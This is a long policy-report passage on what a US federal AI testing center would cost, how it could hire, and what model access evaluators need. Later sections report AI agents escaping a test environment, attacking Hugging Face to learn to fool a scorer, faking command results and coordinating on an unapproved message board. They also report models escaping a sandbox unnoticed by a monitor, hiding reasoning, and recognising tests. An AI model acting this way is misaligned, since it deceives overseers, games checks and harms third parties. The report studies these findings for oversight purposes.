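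The choice also depends on the number of developers. Public companies need thousands of financial audits a year, enough to support an industry of private accountants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that private AI auditing would have to start from scratch, and that with "roughly five frontier labs", government testing "could be faster and more independent". Private auditing will look better if many more companies build frontier models, because federal evaluators could not easily work inside fifty of them.

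### What the government needs to know to supervise auditors

With private auditing, the government can employ fewer evaluators, but it still needs some very good ones. To license auditors, officials have to tell good auditors from bad. They could give every applicant the same model with a dangerous ability hidden in it and see who finds it. Someone in the government would first have to build that model and know how hard the ability is to find.

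Officials also have to understand the reports. An official who has never built a scaffold would struggle to tell whether a low hacking score came from a weak model or a poor setup. If two auditors use different methods on rival models, officials can't tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. The center could solve that problem by writing and maintaining standard tests for every auditor to run.

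Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of catastrophe. The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Some reports would need a decision within days, and both the auditor and the developer might be wrong about the danger, so Commerce would need people who could repeat the key test quickly.

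Supervising auditors would also involve repeat tests, like those that helped expose false reports in Gujarat. If five developers each released four major models a year, auditors would produce 20 evaluations. Repeating one in five would take four full federal evaluations, as many as the frontier model reports NIST expects the center to publish in 2027 without extra money. Even fairly light supervision of private auditors could therefore take up most of the center's present testing capacity.

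## What a capable testing center would cost

The center needs more federal evaluators than $10 million a year can pay for, whether they test every frontier model or mostly check the work of private auditors. The Institute for Progress's itemized estimate is $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million a year for one equipped to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it.

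### How the estimate works

NIST counts seventeen tasks for the center in the White House's July 2025 Action Plan. The Institute for Progress sorted the center's tasks into four groups, spoke with people at leading evaluation organizations, and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies. It budgeted about $350,000 a year for each technical employee.

That figure starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The think tank multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other running costs, because NIST spends about $1.78 on internal operations for every dollar of salary. NIST's 2027 request comes to about $200,000 per new worker, which covers only pay and benefits. The think tank used one rate for all staff and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

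The four groups of tasks account for $52 million of the $84 million budget. Part of the remaining $32 million pays for leadership and support staff. The Institute for Progress then adds 10 percent of all staff costs for other overhead. It adds another 18 percent of the resulting total, 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. The whole budget is therefore staff costs × 1.10 × 1.18, or about 1.3 times staff costs, which implies staff costs of about $64.7 million.

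The first four amounts in the table come from the think tank. The other amounts and all the staff numbers are calculated from its percentages and its $350,000 rate. The think tank has also published a spreadsheet listing each cost.

| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
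| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | |
| Computing | $5.7 million | |

The Institute for Progress says it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but the table has one for every four. With the stated ratios, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. The 10 percent for overhead may also count some costs twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already includes running costs. In one place the think tank describes $84 million as the least the center needs, and in another as the most it would cost. It is safer to read the figure as roughly $75 million to $85 million for the staff and tasks the think tank describes.

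The estimate of 70 people to build tests could easily be wrong. The Institute for Progress expects to move many of them to other work once the first tests are finished, which won't be possible if new models keep becoming too capable for the hacking tests to measure. But the center doesn't have to build everything itself. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks of AI in chemistry produced through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The institute kept its staffing figures low partly because outside researchers can do much of the work on hidden backdoors and on resistance to attack.

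By the same arithmetic, the limited center would have about 57 people and $1.8 million for computing. It could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards. It would have little time to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects, and it could not help companies protect their models from theft. The President's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for roughly this version. But NIST prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the two models whose hacking abilities prompted the think tank's report.

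### Whether $5.7 million buys enough computing

The computing cost is the weakest part of the estimate, because the Institute for Progress sets it as a share of staff costs. The actual cost will depend on how many models the center tests, how long each attempt runs and how often evaluators repeat it.

Short tests are cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on tasks such as coding and web browsing. This cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. With $5.7 million, the center could repeat all of those runs about 140 times a year.

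Long attempts can cost much more. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how one of the company's models, working with a researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so a government would want to know about this kind of ability before a model's release. An evaluator who stopped the model after spending $10,000 might well have concluded that it couldn't find the weakness.

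At $100,000 an attempt, $5.7 million would pay for 57 attempts a year, or fewer than five for each of the twelve reports a year that NIST hopes to publish from 2029. The limited center's $1.8 million would pay for one or two per report. Ten attempts at a single task of this size would cost $1 million. Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones, because a model can stop once it succeeds but otherwise runs until the money or time is gone.

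Most tests would be shorter than this. The center could screen a model with short tests and save the long ones for the most worrying abilities. Developers may also let it test their models for free, though the center would then depend on their generosity. Even so, the computing budget looks too small to test several frontier models a year on tasks that take days. Quadrupling it would raise the total to about $101 million, close to the $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks the center will need.

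The center faces a different cost for models that anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones, because it has to run them on chips it owns or rents. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $5.7 million would rent about 217 chips for a year, leaving nothing for tests of American companies' models.

Some tests can't run on ordinary rented machines. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a secure cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips, cut off from outside networks and built to withstand hackers working for foreign governments. Evaluators would use it to examine a developer's model weights or run tests that draw on nuclear weapons data. At the same assumed rental price, the chips alone would cost between $3.4 million and $13.5 million a year, and the security would cost far more.

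FAS estimates that an enlarged center with this facility would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, and another $67 million to $155 million a year to run with 80 to 150 technical staff. The running costs overlap with the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate, which has no separate line for a secure building. Spread over five years, the setup cost would add $31 million to $55 million a year. Congress could reduce this cost by building in stages, or by having the center use the Energy Department's classified computers at first, which FAS also suggests. A secure facility takes a long time to build, so money approved after an emergency would not provide one in time.

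### The British comparison

Supporters of a larger center usually compare it with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests many of the same companies' models. UK AISI has £66 million a year (about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate), slightly more than the Institute for Progress wants for the American center.

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ, mostly because they count different money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The lower ratio is consistent with an American budget of $15 million, the figure the Institute for Progress uses. That figure is the $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10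 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. The $4.3 million that NIST received in 2025 was probably part of that loan. Because the loan is temporary, the Associated Press ratio is the better guide to what the center can count on.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the British institute as backed by a larger sum, £360 million, and compares this with the $10 million that the American center receives in a year. At £66 million a year, £360 million is more than five years' funding, so the two figures aren't comparable as yearly budgets.

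| | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| Increase under way | $27 million requested for 2027 | £120 million extra, over an unstated period |
| Staff | Probably about 30 | At least 100 |
| Top ordinary salary | $195,200 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Who can apply | US citizens | People of any nationality, for some posts |

The figure of about 30 staff at the American center is an inference. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British AI Security Institute had more than three times the center's staff, and The New York Times had counted roughly 100 people at the institute in May. A budget of $10 million also covers about 29 people at $350,000 each. But the institute lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the American center could have somewhat more than 30 people.

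Outside its own budget, the British institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computers and can award over £15 million in research grants. Answering a parliamentary question, a minister put total British investment in public computing at up to £2 billion by 2030 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The public computers are useful for research and for testing downloadable models, but less useful for testing Claude or ChatGPT, which run on computers that their developers control. To test those models, British evaluators also need the companies to give them access. The United States has large public supercomputers too, at the Energy Department's laboratories, but the center would have to arrange to use them.

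In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as $161 million. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's yearly budget to about £106 million, or $142 million, so the $84 million figure is already out of date if the British budget is the standard.

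The same announcement includes an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will look for biological threats rather than test AI models, so its needs are different, but its planners evidently expect its model use to far exceed $5.7 million a year.

According to the Institute for Progress, the American testing center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own. This figure is hard to reproduce. The British institute's £66 million budget is about 0.005 percent of the roughly £1.3 trillion the British government spends each year. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in federal spending is about $350 million. To reach $850 million, the British total would have to be about £540 billion, which is close to what government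 departments spend on day-to-day services, without state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. The think tank may have used a narrower total like this for Britain, or a larger budget for the British institute.

Even $350 million would be 35 times the center's appropriation, so the comparison shows that Britain gives this work a higher priority. But it is a poor guide to how much the work costs. A hacking test of a new OpenAI model takes about the same number of evaluators in Washington as in London, regardless of the size of the government. An American center might need more money because it has more companies to work with and more agencies to advise, but those differences wouldn't require ten times the British budget.

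### Pay

Low federal pay is the most familiar explanation for the center's small staff. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a job for an AI research scientist there at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. Leading AI companies pay some researchers millions a year.

But the British institute has nearly the same pay ceiling and has hired far more people. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The institute reaches these salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Without the allowance, the best-paid technical staff would earn about $100,000, well below the American ceiling.

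Many staff at the British institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some called the job a "tour of duty", the phrase Kratsios used for what the American center needs. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The institute also offers evaluators early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and the chance to publish. An American center with a larger budget could offer most of these without raising salaries.

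Higher pay would still help with senior researchers, who have the most to lose by leaving industry. The Institute for Progress expects that the center will need to pay them more than the normal ceiling allows. NIST can already do this in a few cases through senior scientific posts that have their own pay scale. Other special authorities make hiring faster. Direct hire lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants, and the "excepted service" covers jobs outside the normal competitive process. These authorities matter as much as the money, because the best candidates may accept another offer while their federal application is being processed.

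The higher salary limit in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would allow raises of roughly $100,000 per person. Giving that to 50 people would cost $5 million a year before benefits, about 6 percent of the $84 million budget. The main obstacle to these raises is that Congress has to change the rules. The center could not afford to match industry pay, because paying 185 people $1 million each would cost $185 million, more than twice the whole budget. Any realistic plan therefore depends on people who will accept a large pay cut.

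Company shares widen the pay gap. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the British institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. American law also generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their investments. To work for the government, an engineer may therefore have to sell shares in a fast-growing AI company and give up more in future gains than the government could pay over a whole career.

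Congress could also put the evaluators outside the civil service. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for the Commerce Department. A private organization or university runs such a center under a long-term government contract, as at most Energy Department laboratories, and can generally set salaries outside the federal scale. Creating one would take time, and higher salaries would push the cost per person above $350,000. CAISI has also invited guest researchers for narrower projects, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

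### Hiring and keeping staff

On September 30, 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the center's teams as not hiring, including the hacking team and the chemistry and biology team. A month earlier, the British institute was taking applications for its hacking team. A larger appropriation would probably reopen hiring, but other limits would remain.

The center employs only US citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The British institute can hire people of any nationality for some posts and allows some work from home, though applicants need a security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The American citizenship rule excludes many foreign researchers at American AI companies and universities, however much the center can pay.

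Security clearances also delay hiring. In September 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it tried to rebuild its workforce after cuts, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The center's main evaluations are unclassified, which means many of its new staff could start sooner. But evaluators who work with intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons data would have to wait, and more funding for the center wouldn't speed up their background checks, because another agency runs them.

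Approved posts can also stay empty. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to a Government Accountability Office review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The 34 new posts in NIST's request could stay empty too if the center can't find suitable people or soon loses them.

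The center's recent history won't reassure applicants. In February 2025, NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025). Most probationary employees are recent hires, and the center, founded in 2023, had many of them. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Both articles describe planned cuts, so they don't show how many people the center lost. But a researcher choosing between an AI company and the government would remember that the newest employees were the first to face layoffs.

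The center has also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center's staff of about 30 to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. Money can't quickly make up for these losses, because senior evaluators judge candidates, train new colleagues and decide which tests are worth building.

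Britain's institute has also faced disruptions. It has an interim director, and in July 2026 the new government decided to break up the department that housed it. Computer Weekly reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, that the reorganization would take a year, or about three generations of frontier models. But the institute has kept its long-term funding commitments and was still recruiting that August, while the American center has had no permanent director and no budget it can plan around.

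The British institute took nearly three years to reach about 100 people. If the American center grew at that pace from 30, it would reach the 185 people in the $84 million estimate in about four years. By the think tank's percentages, it would need about $30 million at the end of the first year of hiring, close to the President's request, and about $47 million at the end of the second. At first, any money beyond that would be useful mainly for computing, outside contracts and the secure facility.

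## What access evaluators need

A testing center with a larger, better-paid staff would still depend on AI companies for access to their models. No federal law requires a developer to show the government a model before releasing it, so the companies largely decide what evaluators see and when, which limits what tests can find.

### Levels of access

The most basic form of access is the public interface, the app or paid API that any customer can use. Evaluators can use it to find out what an ordinary criminal could get from the model today, and whether the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. They can't see what the model could do without those safeguards. They may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it before the model answered. The developer can also read whatever they type, which is a problem if the test is sensitive.

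Evaluators learn more about what a model can do from a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals no longer lower its scores. Those capabilities matter even if the public version refuses to use them, since people keep finding ways around safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Evaluators still need the public version to test the safeguards. Neither version necessarily shows how the model reached its answer.

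Evaluators need access to the model's written reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text might show, for example, that a model failed a hacking test because it misread one of its tools, which a better scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) would fix. But models don't write down everything they work out, and the reasons they give aren't always the real ones.

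A developer's internal records and training details can show evaluators what happens outside the test. The records include logs of how the company's staff and AI agents use the model, reports of past misbehavior, and the company's own test results. Evaluators could use them to compare how the model behaves in tests and in ordinary work. They could also check whether the training data contained the test questions, which would inflate the model's score. But the company may not have kept the relevant logs, and outsiders may not know which records to request.

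Evaluators have the deepest access when they have the model's weights. They can then run the model on their own machines as often as they like, without the developer watching, and examine the network as it runs. They can also train it further on a dangerous task to see what an attacker could do with a stolen copy. Even so, researchers understand only part of what happens inside a network, and the weights contain no usable record of how the developer trained the model or now uses it.

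Anyone can download the weights of some Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2, so the center can examine those models more closely than American models whose developers keep the weights private.

### The center's agreements with developers

The center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the center access to major new models before and after their public release. The center and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and the center planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as not legally binding.

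The center later renegotiated both agreements to match its 2025 instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither of NIST's announcements names Meta, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. Meta signed the White House accord that September.

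By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so the center can often measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses. The announcement doesn't mention written reasoning, training records or weights, but it is only a summary, and the agreements may cover some of these.

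President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created another route to access for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to build a classified benchmark, whose results will determine which models qualify. The Institute for Progress says CISA still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release. Developers of qualifying models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave evaluators only a weekend would apparently still comply.

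The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public can't tell whether it gives evaluators any access beyond ordinary use of the model.

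*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government is inviting rather than compelling developers to take part in testing, so a company may refuse. Refusing could still carry a risk, since the Commerce Department has already used export controls against two Anthropic models. But evaluators can't plan their work around a company's fear of government action. They need to know which version of a model they will get, and for how long.

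### Classified tests and the Energy Department

Some tests are secret. A good question about nuclear weapons design can reveal which steps are hard and what the government knows about them, so an evaluator can't type it into a model running on a company's ordinary servers. Either the developer has to put a copy of the model on a network approved for classified information, or experts have to write unclassified questions that require similar skills.

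On a classified network, people with security clearances ask the questions and judge the answers. Many of the people who can do this for nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department's laboratories. The network has no connection to the internet, so the evaluators have to bring in the scaffold and any other software the model needs. If the setup works badly, the developer's engineers can't help unless they have clearances too. The experts may only be able to describe a dangerous result to the company in general terms, which makes the problem harder to fix.

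Unclassified questions avoid most of these problems, and evaluators can use them to test many models quickly. But a high score shows only that a model might be able to do the classified task. A sensible approach would be to screen every model with unclassified questions and save the classified test for those that score high.

The center's agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories were among the group's first members in 2024. NIST does not report how many of the 40 evaluations used classified material.

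### Before release and before internal use

The agreements and the executive order both focus on the period before a model reaches the public or trusted partners. They don't clearly give the government a right to see a model before the developer's own employees start using it, and a developer may never release some models. The SAFE AI Act would also cover use inside the company.

OpenAI's July incident shows how much access to internal models can matter. A research prototype that OpenAI had built for internal use was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company later released, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Even an excellent government test tied to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed the more dangerous model.

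Testing before internal use is harder to schedule because there is no launch date. Developers try out many unfinished versions during training, and an early version may lack abilities that appear a few weeks later. Congress or the center could choose an event that triggers testing, such as a company letting a new model change its own code or connect to outside systems. Evaluators would then have to repeat some tests as training continued, which would take more staff than one review before release.

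### Results that are harder to trust

A model's written reasoning is becoming less informative, even to evaluators with full access to it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including their need to reason in writing. The institute measured how hard a math problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

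Researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Newer models were better at this, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they would leave something out without being told to. But evaluators now have less reason to assume that a model didn't consider something just because its transcript doesn't mention it.

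Watching only a model's actions also has limits. In another experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off test environment, while a monitoring program checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got out without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. The rate was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer model that the institute did not identify. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

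In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations might become less effective. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. That probably includes a hacking campaign lasting several days, but may not include a model quietly doing a worse job than it could.

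Models can also recognize tests. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching. The company also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

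A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would with a customer, but evaluators can't tell from the test alone. If it behaves well, it may be safe, or it may have given the answers it thought evaluators wanted. Bad behavior is somewhat stronger evidence, though a model might break a rule more readily if it believes nothing in the test is real.

More realistic tests would help, since a model can detect a test from inconsistent data. Evaluators could also look at how the model behaves outside tests. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehavior, but it holds the records itself. An outside evaluator who can't see them has to rely on test results, which are less reliable when the model can detect that it is being tested.

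### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, received access to some of these records after the July incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems escaped their test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised, unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

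Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening paragraph, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reprinted. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and let them talk to its staff. They took no payment from the company.

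The agents' reasoning changed the explanation for the attack. In July, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the problems. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any problem. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer that might reject answers they had got by cheating. Their actions alone would not have shown this, because taking data from Hugging Face fits either explanation.

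However, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had altered the original records behind the transcripts. Even so, evaluators who receive a company's logs need a way to check them, such as a second copy that the model can't access.

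OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow set of questions. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says in its opening statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

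The investigators also couldn't run the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but couldn't test whether the model would attack again if the task changed slightly, or find out what in its training had made it so persistent. According to The Decoder, METR considers the causes of such behavior a central question and wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

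Three people could not read all those transcripts in six days, so they had AI models do much of the reading. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and in at least one case an AI summary failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. OpenAI covered the computing, which would have cost about $400,000 at its ordinary prices. That is more than a fifth of the $1.8 million annual computing budget in the Institute for Progress estimate for the limited version of the center. The center could not do many investigations like this without a larger budget or free computing from the company under investigation.

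### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards, so every copy outside the company is another target. Evaluators can avoid needing a copy by working at the company's offices, as METR did, or by sending the company test programs to run. Neither works well for secret tests, because the developer could see them. The secure federal cluster that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would let evaluators keep their tests secret, but companies would have to trust the government to protect their models.

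A version without safeguards can also do damage during testing. In 2026 UK AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reconsidered their design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer could reasonably ask an evaluator to have such protections before handing over its most capable model. The same requirement should apply to developers, since OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face.

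Trade secrets are the other main concern. The Institute for Progress points out that companies keep much of what they know about their models' abilities from competitors. A rival could use training details to catch up, or use raw reasoning to train its own model. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets they learn at work, and private evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements. Internal logs may also contain customers' data, but a company could start by sharing the records of its own employees and agents.

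These concerns justify some limits better than others. OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep its prototype's weights secure. Protecting trade secrets seems a weaker reason for the investigators to leave out the quality of its planned fixes, though six days was too short to examine everything. The center could reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance with each developer which records evaluators will get after a serious incident and who decides what to redact. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer could still back out after learning what the records contained.

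## Whether public agencies can keep up

Evaluators who get all the access they ask for can still finish too late. Developers replace their models every few months, so a careful report may describe a model that most customers have already stopped using. Pessimists think public agencies will always be in this position, however much money Congress gives them. They start from three premises:

- The abilities of frontier models change within months.
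- Federal budgets and laws take years.
- Most knowledge of what the newest models can do stays inside the companies that build them.

They conclude that the government's understanding of AI will always be out of date, and that any rules based on it will fit models that no longer matter.

### The pacing problem

People made this argument about other technologies long before modern AI. David Collingridge's version, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), was that while a technology is new, a government can still change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for the government to change it easily. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while law changes in small steps. The gap is usually called the "pacing problem", which Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and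 Joseph Herkert used as the subtitle of a 2011 book on emerging technologies and legal oversight.

People who accept the argument draw opposite lessons from it. Thierer has used it to argue for "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and guidance that officials can revise quickly. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI development until a regulator is ready.

The Institute for Progress wants a much larger testing center, but it agrees with the pessimists that little information about AI reaches the government. It describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent, general and "sanitized", and says that even public knowledge about AI tends to circulate among experts rather than agencies. Nobody has time to answer questions such as whether the AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws an attacker could use.

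The pessimists must also assume that officials can't learn much between one budget or law and the next. An agency that already has evaluators, tests and agreements with developers can examine a new model without asking Congress for anything. The slow budget process limits how many models the agency can examine, but it doesn't have to delay each test.

### One budget request and the models since

Federal agencies usually start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. The table compares NIST's 2027 request, which predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with what has happened since.

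| Date | Models and incidents | Federal money and law |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | | NIST prepares the request for $27 million |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview goes to selected organizations; GPT-5.5 is out by May 1 | |
| May | | House committee approves its 2027 spending bill |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5; GLM-5.2 | Executive order on voluntary reviews; export controls on the two Claude models; House committee approves a $20 million authorization |
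| July | Kimi K3; OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Obernolte puts the center's eventual need at about $100 million a year |
| August | GLM-5.3 | White House finishes its unpublished review framework |
| October | | Fiscal year 2027 begins with the center at its 2026 rate |
| November | | Senate committee posts its 2027 bill; sponsors outline the SAFE AI Act |
| December | UK AISI reports on GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 | Stopgap funding expires on December 11 |
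| July 2028 | | Most SAFE AI Act measures would start, if the bill became law in January 2027 |

Congress has not yet voted on final funding for a request that the spring's models had already made outdated. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want 18 months to prepare most of its measures, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in less than three months.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the computing power sold each quarter will quadruple in 18 months. An agency that starts planning 18 months ahead is still spending under that plan 30 months after planning began, when the quarterly figure would be about ten times as high. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year compared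 with two and a half times now.

The growth in chip sales affects evaluators mainly through cost. Developers can let their models work on a problem for longer, and an evaluator who can't afford to do the same may underestimate what the models can do. But chip sales don't translate directly into dangerous abilities, and a testing center doesn't need ten times the staff because companies bought ten times the chips.

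The executive branch moved much faster than Congress. The President signed the order on voluntary reviews about two months after Mythos Preview came out, and the Commerce Department used its existing powers to impose export controls ten days later. But these quick actions left much unresolved. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, just after the restrictions took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which offered developers coding abilities similar to those of leading American models for as little as a quarter of the price.

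### The Mythos episode

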